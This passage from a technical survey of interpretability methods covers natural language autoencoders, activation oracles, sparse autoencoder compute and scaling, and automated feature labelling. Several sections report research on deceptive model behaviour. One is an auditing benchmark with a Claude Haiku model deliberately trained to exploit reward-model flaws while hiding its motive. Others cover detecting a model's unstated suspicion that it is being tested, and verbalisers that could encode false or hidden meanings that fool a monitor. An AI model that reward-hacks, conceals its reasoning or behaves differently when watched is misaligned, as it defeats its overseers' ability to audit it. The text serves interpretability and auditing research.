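Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward, then improves the pair. It is needed because the text consists of separate word choices, and no gradient can pass back through them from the reconstructor to the verbaliser. For open-weight models, each step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of activation vectors and sample several descriptions of each.
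2. Run every description through the reconstructor and measure the squared error.
3. Make the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that had the lowest error in their group, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point.
4. Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary regression to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

Explained variance rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount.

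### Themes instead of a fixed list

An SAE latent has the same direction every time it fires, so a researcher can label it once, count how often it recurs and remove it. An NLA generates a new description for each vector, which can express combinations that no single latent covers. But it doesn't produce a list of patterns, and two descriptions may word the same thing differently, so a researcher has to search or group the descriptions to find out whether anything recurs.

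Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. To test this approach, they ran an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared at earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. But recurrence is weaker evidence than ten separate observations, because neighbouring vectors share most of their context and the same verbaliser could repeat the same mistake.

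### Checking the text against the network

One check is to edit a description and see whether the network's behaviour follows. Asked to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally finishes with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the results. They then added it to the network's own vector at the line break:

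*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the steering strength. The steering worked about half the time, with some odd endings such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". This shows the reconstructor can turn words into a direction that affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, since a direction built from text about mice might promote "mouse" in any poem.

A second experiment partly deals with this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a direction that raised the rate of odd answers more than a random direction did, even though the edit didn't specify an answer. However, the behaviour was fragile and didn't reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

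The most convincing case was backed by evidence from outside the network. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the switch. In four other transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions also mentioned that language early, while mentions of unrelated languages stayed near zero. The team suspected faulty training examples and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. This single success doesn't give a hit rate, which would also require counting the leads that failed.

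Some claims cannot be checked against outside evidence, such as the claim that a model privately suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this claim by changing conditions that should affect the suspicion. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when the researchers steered the model towards a "this is a test" direction, and less often when they steered it away. More realistic prompts also tended to reduce the mentions. The descriptions suggested such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated it. The researchers treat this as a relative measure, not an estimate of how strongly the model holds a belief.

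### How much of the text is wrong

NLAs often confabulate, producing fluent but false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that the Opus 4.6 NLA was 64% accurate for claims about themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Because NLAs confabulate, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods.

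Smaller models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models and also trained their own. A judge model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. The table gives the share of claims that the source contradicted or didn't support:

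| Model under study | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

These figures measure agreement with the source. A network may be anticipating something the source hasn't mentioned yet, so an unsupported claim isn't always wrong about the network. The descriptions were also informative, since a judge given only the released NLAs' text correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the source.

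More training doesn't seem to reduce confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant during training in their Claude NLAs, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose along with reconstruction quality in all three models they trained.

Flow-NLA replaces the standard reward, which measures how well a reconstructor can guess the vector *h* from the text alone. The best single guess depends only on the average of all the vectors that fit the text. Suppose *h* is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The word "horizontal" rules out half the options, but left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the standard reward doesn't improve. Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of *h* and rewards the verbaliser when the text helps to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, the reconstructor can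 use "horizontal" to conclude that *h* points right. Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in confabulation, but most claims were still unsupported.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the verbaliser's descriptions, because a consistent relabelling that the reconstructor reverses leaves every score unchanged. For example, if the verbaliser wrote "angry" for every calm user and "calm" for every angry one, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, reconstruction would be perfect but a human reader would be wrong every time.

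Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start and the penalty for drifting to keep the text in ordinary English. They also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction quality fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a code hidden in word choice or order. These tests wouldn't detect the angry–calm code, because a paraphrase or translation preserves the false meaning.

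Replacing the reconstructor with one not trained alongside the verbaliser is a better test for that. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) did this on small synthetic networks whose true content was known. All five standard training runs developed false claims that the reconstruction relied on. With the independent reconstructor, the share of false claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Denamganaï tried a similar swap on two released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the independent reconstructor was no worse than the original at telling true accounts from false ones. Gemma-3-12B's own reconstructor had some advantage, but a private code didn't explain why either NLA performed poorly.

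A simpler explanation is that a small part of the text can be enough for the reconstructor. Zhang and Turner repeated the warm start on Qwen2.5-7B with deliberately false summaries. The resulting NLA reached an explained variance of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. The false summaries still usually quoted the passage's last word correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA trained to write only the final paragraph, which concerns the last token, reached an explained variance of 0.67.

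Dingeto found something similar by changing one claim at a time in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA. Only about 2% of specific claims clearly affected reconstruction when changed. This figure is a lower bound, because a related check missed most cases of a topic known to be present. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead, removing true ones hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging a single claim. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

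### Models trained to answer questions

Older methods train a model on questions whose answers are already known. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) defined the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They recorded activations from conversations in which an instruction set some property, such as the assistant's tone, and generated questions and answers about that property. They then trained a decoder model to answer the questions from the activations.

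*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) broadened the training to about a million examples by combining the LatentQA data with yes-or-no classification questions and a task of predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. When tested on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the resulting activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat the best available method on three of four auditing tasks.

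A researcher can ask an oracle about a specific property, but the question suggests an answer. An NLA isn't asked a question, so a mention of Russian in its description is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

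Good answers may also come from the source text rather than from anything the network has computed. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six sets of factual questions. A Llama model trained on LatentQA averaged 64% from activations, and the ordinary Llama model also averaged 64% from the text alone. For a Ministral model, the averages were 61% from activations and 68% from text. The secret-word task avoids this problem because the word isn't in the prompt.

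Later tests were less favourable to oracles. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), an oracle scored 0.55 at predicting which of two answers a model was about to give, where guessing scores 0.5. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and gave the oracle activations from more layers. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, but the oracles became noticeably easier to use.

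### Whether the descriptions help an auditor

The main benchmark for NLAs uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The model learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented academic study. An AI agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAE latents revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

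The NLA had trained only on generic text, but it started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held traces of the invented study. The choice of layer also mattered, and descriptions from an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the network didn't mention the motive. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, which included those about the invented study, plain search worked well and the NLA didn't help. When they could search all the training data, they looked mainly at the later stages of training, and the NLA raised their success rate.

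The advantage disappeared on behaviour that nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising responses to mostly real user prompts and measured what happened when they edited the prompts. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another model then tried to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Giving it the output of NLAs, activation oracles or SAEs did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The NLA text usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

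Denamganaï's test was less demanding. A judge model had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the other accounts had one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given NLA text, and 92% to 100% when given the transcript. One question the transcript couldn't settle was whether a hint had caused the model's answer. A simple probe found this information in the activations, but very little of it appeared in the NLA text.

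Descriptions can still reveal things that a model fails to report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. It was nearly always more accurate when given NLA descriptions than when given the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions may be unnecessary for facts of this kind if a stronger model reads the text.

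Bazzani and Mossing also improved the training recipe by giving the verbaliser 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted summary of earlier positions, and then rewarding verifiably true claims during a final 50 iterations. Their version beat the standard NLA on most tests and made fewer false claims. When they penalised false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Scores on every test improved over the first 100 iterations, but scores for identifying a book's period, or the method behind a maths answer, later fell while reconstruction kept improving. The version of an NLA with the best reconstruction may therefore not be the most useful for auditing, so it is better to choose between versions by testing them on auditing tasks.

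## Storage, computing cost and scaling

A researcher can train an SAE for one layer of a small language model in about half a day on a single GPU. The computing required increases with the number of layers, the size of the network and the size of the dictionary. Labelling and testing the latents can cost more than training the SAE.

### The arithmetic of one training run

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where an activation vector has 2,304 entries. The encoder and decoder each have one weight for each pair of latent and entry, so together they have 2 × 73,728 × 2,304, or about 340 million, weights.

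For each token, a plain implementation uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much work again, so training costs about six operations per weight per token. With 500 million tokens, the total is

6 × 340 million × 500 million ≈ 10¹⁸ operations

The studied network also has to process the text. It isn't being trained, so it needs only two operations per weight. Gemma-2-2B has about 2 billion weights in its 26 layers, and the program can stop about halfway, at layer 12. The forward passes therefore add roughly another 10¹⁸ operations, about as many as the SAE needs.

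The A100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, has a rated peak of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed the whole job would take under two hours, but Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours per SAE on one A100. GPUs rarely reach their peak because they spend time moving data, so this kind of estimate is better for comparing plans than for predicting when a run will finish. Other details of a setup can affect computing time more than its size does. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 A100-hours for an SAE on Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for one on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the same text and ratio of latents to dimensions.

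For small dictionaries, running the studied network takes most of the compute. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a set of 30 SAEs took 17 hours on Gemma-2-2B and 60 hours on Gemma-2-9B, using the same two GPUs. Both the time and the network's parameter count rose about 3.5-fold. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also found that producing activations took most of the compute in each step.

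Sparsity becomes useful for reducing computation when dictionaries are very large. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU code that skips latents with zero activation, which in theory cuts the computation by up to a factor of six. Only the encoder's forward calculation still has to go through every latent, because it must score them all to determine which are active.

Memory is a separate limit. With a dictionary of 16 million latents, a batch of 131,072 tokens produces about 2.2 trillion scores, or 4.4 TB at two bytes each. Gao and colleagues split their largest SAE into 512 parts to fit it across many GPUs. They say a naive implementation could have been ten times slower at that scale.

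Covering more layers doesn't require more forward passes, since one pass produces activations at every layer, but each layer needs its own SAE and storage. *ScopeSAE* (2026) instead trains one SAE across nine candidate layers of a small Llama model, with an extra backward pass to score the layers. A run on 100 million tokens took 7.9 hours on one GPU. Studying how patterns develop during training also takes a lot of computing time, because every saved version of the network needs new SAEs. For *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026), this took about 192 hours on one H200, a newer Nvidia GPU, even though the network was a very small image model.

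### How many activations to store

A researcher can send activations straight from the network to the SAE or store them first. Storing them makes sense when several SAEs will use the same data, because the network then runs its forward passes only once. But the files are large. A vector from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so 1.28 billion vectors from one layer take up 10.5 TB, and the same number from each of the 32 layers would take up 336 TB.

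Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, studied how many of these vectors need to be different. They stored a limited number, called the buffer, and trained on it repeatedly. For each combination of four dictionary sizes and three training lengths, they varied the buffer size while keeping the total number of training examples fixed, for 96 runs in all. The SAEs were BatchTopK models with an average of 32 active latents, trained on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B.

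Explained variance rose quickly as small buffers grew, then levelled off. The table shows the smallest buffer they tested that came within 0.005 of the best result, when training used 1.28 billion examples:

| Latents | Best explained variance | Buffer needed | Passes over the buffer | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 0.16 TB |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 0.33 TB |
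| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 0.66 TB |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.31 TB |

Storage falls by a factor equal to the number of passes, which ranges from 8 to 64. The buffer grows in proportion to the dictionary, at about 1,250 different vectors per latent. The same levelling off appeared at an early and a late layer, in three Qwen models, with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and on mathematical text and Python code.

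The 64-fold storage saving is partly a result of long training. With 16,000 latents, doubling the training from 640 million to 1.28 billion examples raised the best explained variance only from 0.652 to 0.653. Most of the storage saved would have held examples that barely improved this dictionary.

### What replaying can't replace

More passes over a buffer help the SAE fit features that are already in it, but they can't add a missing one. If a feature occurs on a fraction *p* of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that a buffer of *U* tokens doesn't contain it is

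(1 − *p*)^*U*

A feature that occurs once in a million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a buffer of 1 million tokens, and almost no chance of being absent from one of 20 million. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, the chance of absence is 82% with a buffer of 20 million, 20% with 160 million and practically zero with 1.28 billion. Tokens from one document aren't independent, so real buffers miss rare features more often than this calculation suggests.

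Such a loss would barely change explained variance, because a feature this rare contributes almost nothing to the average. Someone looking for a rare concept should therefore use a larger buffer than the table recommends, or add text about that concept.

To describe the trade-off for common features, Koriagin and colleagues convert each buffer into an effective number of fresh examples. Let *N* be the total number of training examples and *R* = *N*/*U* − 1 the number of times each vector repeats. Then

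*N*_eff = *U* [1 + *R*\*(1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))]

The constant *R*\* sets how quickly repeated vectors become less useful. A repeated vector is almost as useful as a new one while *R* is much smaller than *R*\*, but further passes add almost nothing once *R* is much larger, and *N*_eff can't exceed *U*(1 + *R*\*). The fitted *R*\* is about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000. A buffer of 20 million vectors used 64 times is equivalent to about 466 million fresh examples for the smaller dictionary, but only 181 million for the larger one.

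They then model explained variance as a ceiling minus two penalties, one that shrinks as the dictionary grows and one that shrinks as *N*_eff grows. In six of the 12 combinations of dictionary size and training length, this model gave the same buffer size as the experiments. In the other six it gave twice that size, so it never underestimated the buffer needed.

They also ran four other tests on 24 of the SAEs. Scores for automated interpretation stayed high at every buffer size, and accuracy at predicting labelled properties from the latents hardly changed. But feature absorption did not improve steadily with more varied data, and it got worse in the dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 latents. This fits the earlier explanation that absorption comes from the pressure to use few latents, which more varied text doesn't remove.

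Each setting had only one training run, so the experiments don't show whether a small buffer gives the same latents each time. It may not, since Ghosh and Mathai found that individual patterns needed far more text to stabilise than overall reconstruction did.

Replaying also saves computation, but less than it saves storage, because the SAE still has to train on every example. If *C*_net is the cost of producing one activation vector and *C*_SAE the cost of training on it, computation falls by a factor of

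*N*(*C*_net + *C*_SAE) / (*U* *C*_net + *N* *C*_SAE)

Reaching layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 7 billion operations per token. Training an SAE with 16,000 latents takes about 0.8 billion per token, so making 64 passes over stored activations would cut total operations 8.5-fold compared with recomputing them on each pass. An SAE with 128,000 latents needs almost as many operations as the network, and eight passes would cut the total only 1.8-fold. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure actual running times.

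### How the error falls as the dictionary grows

In 2024, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4:

*L* = *A*(*k*) *n*^(−*α*(*k*)) + *B*(*k*)

Here *L* is the share of the variance that the SAE misses, *n* is the dictionary size and *k* is the number of active latents per token. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, at a rate set by *α*(*k*). The second, *B*(*k*), is a floor that no dictionary size can get below. Their fitted values give these predictions:

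| Latents | Error with *k* = 32 | Error with *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 17 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, *α* is about 0.16, so halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many latents. With 128 active latents, *α* is 0.22, and halving it takes 23 times as many. Enlarging the dictionary therefore reduces this part of the error faster when more latents can be active. The formula applies only when *k* is small compared with the number of dimensions.

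The number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of latents. Since the computation per token is proportional to *n*, doubling *n* roughly triples the total computation. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence. They expect this trend to stop holding eventually, because each latent would otherwise receive less and less training. Within the GPT-4 family, SAEs for larger networks needed more latents to reach the same error.

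Templeton and colleagues studied how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. The computation needed is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount, a larger dictionary must be trained for fewer steps. They trained many smaller SAEs and found that the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power of the computation. As computation increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to choose the number of steps for their dictionary of 34 million latents.

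The loss is an imperfect guide to this choice. Most of those 34 million latents were dead, which wasted much of the computation. Gao and colleagues recommend training longer than the lowest-loss rule implies, though not necessarily to full convergence.

If a project needs several dictionary sizes, a Matryoshka SAE can provide them in one training run. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a Matryoshka SAE with dictionaries of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents. Each step took about 1.25 times as long as a step for the largest dictionary alone, or roughly 70% of the combined step time for training all three separately. It takes less compute to shrink an ordinary SAE by keeping only the latents with the highest average squared activation. The Matryoshka versions reconstructed activations better, but the latents kept from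 ordinary SAEs were easier to interpret.

### Curved features and the differences between layers

Gao and colleagues had not expected an error floor, since a large enough dictionary could in principle reconstruct anything. They suggested that some of the activity might be unstructured noise. When they trained SAEs on random noise, the error fell much more slowly with dictionary size, with an exponent of about 0.04 compared with 0.26 for GPT-2 activations.

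A more recent explanation is that the data may be curved. A cyclic concept, such as the days of the week, might lie around a circle instead of along separate directions. Researchers call a curved set like this a feature manifold. A few active latents can only combine into a flat piece, which fits a curved set well only over a short distance. For example, a straight line touching a circle of radius 1 is 0.015 away from it at 10 degrees from the point of contact and 0.06 away at 20 degrees. Doubling the distance makes the gap roughly four times as large.

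In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such shapes explain why SAEs do better at some layers than others. They measured the reconstruction error of 844 published Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and estimated how fast the error fell with dictionary size at each layer. On separate text, they measured two main properties of the activations, intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways nearby vectors vary (one for a circle). Curvature is how sharply the set of vectors bends away from a flat approximation.

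The exponent *α* was high near the input, dropped in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through, close to the relative depth that Gao and colleagues had used. A larger dictionary may therefore help less at a middle layer than the GPT-4 formula suggests. In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in *α* between layers. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together predicted *α* for blocks of layers left out of the fit better than any formula based only on depth.

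In real networks, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets in which they could vary them separately. For most of these datasets, intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. SAEs reconstructed completely flat datasets almost perfectly.

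The experiment shows that curvature can cause this kind of error, but it's less clear how much of the error in Gemma comes from curvature. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, and the larger SAEs had trained for longer. A floor could be estimated at only six layers, where its height followed the order that the theory predicts.

### Where the extra latents go

SAEs could also waste latents on curved features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. As they added latents, each one fired on a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly.

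An SAE can sometimes reduce its loss more by adding a latent for a feature it already represents than by representing a new one. Suppose a circular feature is active on 10% of tokens, and one more latent lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.02. The average loss over all tokens then falls by 0.002. If the same latent instead represented a new feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens, and removed a loss of 1 there, the average would fall by only 0.001. Training would favour the extra latent for the circular feature, although the researcher would learn more from the new feature.

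Michaud and colleagues worked out when this becomes a serious problem. Suppose the feature of rank *i* occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^(−(1+*a*)), and the loss on a feature falls as *n*^(−*b*) when *n* latents represent it. The number of features found then grows in proportion to the number of latents *N* if *b* is larger than *a*, but only as *N*^((1+*b*)/(1+*a*)) if *b* is smaller. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In a simulation with just one curved feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

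Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on the shape of real features. With points on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss could keep falling until about 10,000 latents had been added. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature can be weak or strong, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, and it is their best argument that the problem may not arise in practice.

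They also looked in published SAEs for latents with nearly identical directions, which should appear if many latents covered one curved feature. In Gemma Scope SAEs, only a few dozen latents had a near-duplicate, and in the one SAE they examined further, the near-duplicates were all dead. Near-duplicates were more common in an SAE trained on InceptionV1, but these may simply be copies of the same latent. The evidence so far suggests that curved features don't take up most of the latents in language-model SAEs, though neither *a* nor *b* is known for a real network.

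### Labelling and testing cost more than they seem

Each latent needs a label, usually written by a language model that reads examples of text where the latent fires. If the model reads 2,000 tokens per latent, a dictionary of 16 million latents requires 32 billion tokens, 80% of the 40 billion that Gao and colleagues trained on. At $1 per million tokens, reading them would cost $32,000.

Labelling can account for most of the computation, even for a modest dictionary. A labelling model with 8 billion parameters would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to read 2,000 tokens for each of the 73,728 latents in the earlier example, more than twice as many as training the SAE requires.

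Writing the labels is cheap by comparison. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet wrote about 840,000 short descriptions of Wikipedia topics for about $300. This is closer to a lower bound than a typical price for labelling latents, because describing a known topic doesn't require reading a set of examples first.

Checking a label takes even more text, because a judge has to predict where the latent fires and where it doesn't. Gao and colleagues used their simpler token-sequence program because having GPT-4 do this thoroughly was too expensive. A researcher who only wants to know what share of latents are interpretable can label a random sample of 400, which gives the answer to within about 5 percentage points, however large the dictionary is. Someone looking for a particular concept can run examples of it through the SAE and label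 only the latents that respond.

Other tests can also take more GPU time than training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training 16 SAEs took about 84 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU, while evaluating them took 500 to 650 hours. Evaluation took this long mainly because it covered 244 versions saved at different points in training, at about two to three hours each. Evaluating only the finished SAEs would have taken about 40 hours.

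Comparing dictionaries from two training runs takes much more computation as the dictionaries grow. The strict method pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, and the work grows with the cube of the dictionary size. *Position* (2025), which calls for more attention to whether SAEs give consistent results, used dictionaries of 16,384 latents for one network and 65,536 for another. The larger ones took up to 64 times as much work to match, so the comparison covered only the end of training. Matching each latent to its nearest direction in the other dictionary takes much less computation, but several latents can share one match.

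### Comparing the methods

The table shows how the cost of each method grows for *N* activation vectors with *d* entries each. *K* is the number of clusters, *n* the number of latents and *P* the number of parameters in the network being studied. All the methods also need forward passes to produce the activations.

| Method | Operations to extract patterns | Operations to read one new vector | What needs a label |
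|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | About *Nd* | 2*d* | Nothing, because the researcher chose the concept |
| K-means | 2*NdK* for each pass over the data | 2*dK* | *K* clusters |
| SAE | 12*Ndn*, or less with sparse code | 2*dn* | *n* latents, from thousands to millions |
| Single neurons | None | None | Every neuron of interest, out of 459,000 in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training one full and one partial copy of the network | Up to about 1,000*P* | Nothing, but someone has to read and check the text |

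A difference of means takes so little compute that the main work is collecting labelled examples. Clustering also takes fairly little compute at the scale people have tried. One k-means pass over 4 million vectors from Gemma-2-2B, with 32,000 centres, takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, so 100 passes would take only about 6% as much compute as training the SAE in the earlier example. Clustering needs much more compute if it has to use as much data as a large SAE is trained on and as many centres as that SAE has latents.

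Reading neurons directly requires no training, but the neurons still have to be described. Describing all of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons at 2,000 tokens each would mean reading about 0.9 billion tokens. Running experiments on each neuron, as Tigges and colleagues did, takes more computation. A circuit of 200 neurons needs only 200 descriptions, so the total depends on how much of the network someone wants to explain.

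Most of the computation for an SAE goes into training it, and publishing the SAE lets many researchers use it without repeating that work. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope largely because the expense of training a full set of SAEs was keeping this research inside large companies. Once trained, an SAE with 65,536 latents needs only about 0.5 billion operations to process a vector from Llama-3.1-8B.

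A natural language autoencoder still requires a lot of computation after training. A network with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 trillion operations to write a 500-token description, roughly 15,000 times as many as that SAE. This is reasonable for investigating a few hundred suspicious tokens but not for monitoring every token a model produces.

Producing text descriptions of activations takes less computation if only a small adapter is trained. The adapter converts an activation vector into an input that an unmodified language model can describe. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports training times of 4 to 6 hours on one A100 for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and 9 to 15 hours on three A100s for models with about 70 billion. But the adapter learns from labeled vectors, and producing them first takes additional resources.

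## Labelling a pattern and testing the label

A label is a short description of when a pattern fires, such as "text in Arabic script". A person can write one after reading a few dozen examples. But for large dictionaries, researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another test them, a method called automated interpretation.

### Collecting examples and writing the label

The approach began with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a label. A model then used the label to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, and the label's score was how well these predictions matched the real activations. Over 1,000 labels, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority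 scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test, which required a neuron to fire on all the text that fitted its label and on no other text, and found high error rates even among the most confident labels.

Several later studies build on the pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

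1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the network and its SAE, and record where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens from across the range of activation strengths. Mark the active tokens and list their strengths.
3. Have a language model, in this case Llama 3.1 70B, write a short label.
4. Give a judge model the label and other passages, 100 that activate the latent and 100 that don't, and count its correct predictions.

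The range in step 2 matters because a latent may respond to different things when it fires weakly than when it fires strongly. The model labelled one latent as being about buffers that separate or protect things when it was given only the strongest examples. When it was given examples from the whole range, its label also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy at telling active from inactive passages rose from 74% to 93%. For another latent, the strongest examples were clearly about food and leftovers, but examples from the whole range led the model to write a vague label about prepositions, and accuracy fell from 89% to 54%. Sampling the whole range was slightly better on average. Delisle and Tan use a sensible compromise of up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range.

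Paulo and colleagues found that labels written by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human scored about the same on most tests, while labels from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored a little lower. The human's labels predicted exact activation strengths better, but the sample had only 100 latents.

With image networks, the labelling model looks at images instead of passages. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) tries two ways of showing the model where a feature responds: hiding the inactive parts of each image, or laying a heat map over the image.

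### Four ways to score a label

In detection, the judge reads a whole passage and predicts whether the pattern fires anywhere in it. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. A label can score well without identifying the right token, because knowing the passage's topic may be enough.

Fuzzing tests the label on individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activate the pattern. A label that is vague about context can still score well on this test. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that activates on verbs in phrases such as "this is technically correct". Its label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs also appear in passages where the latent does not activate.

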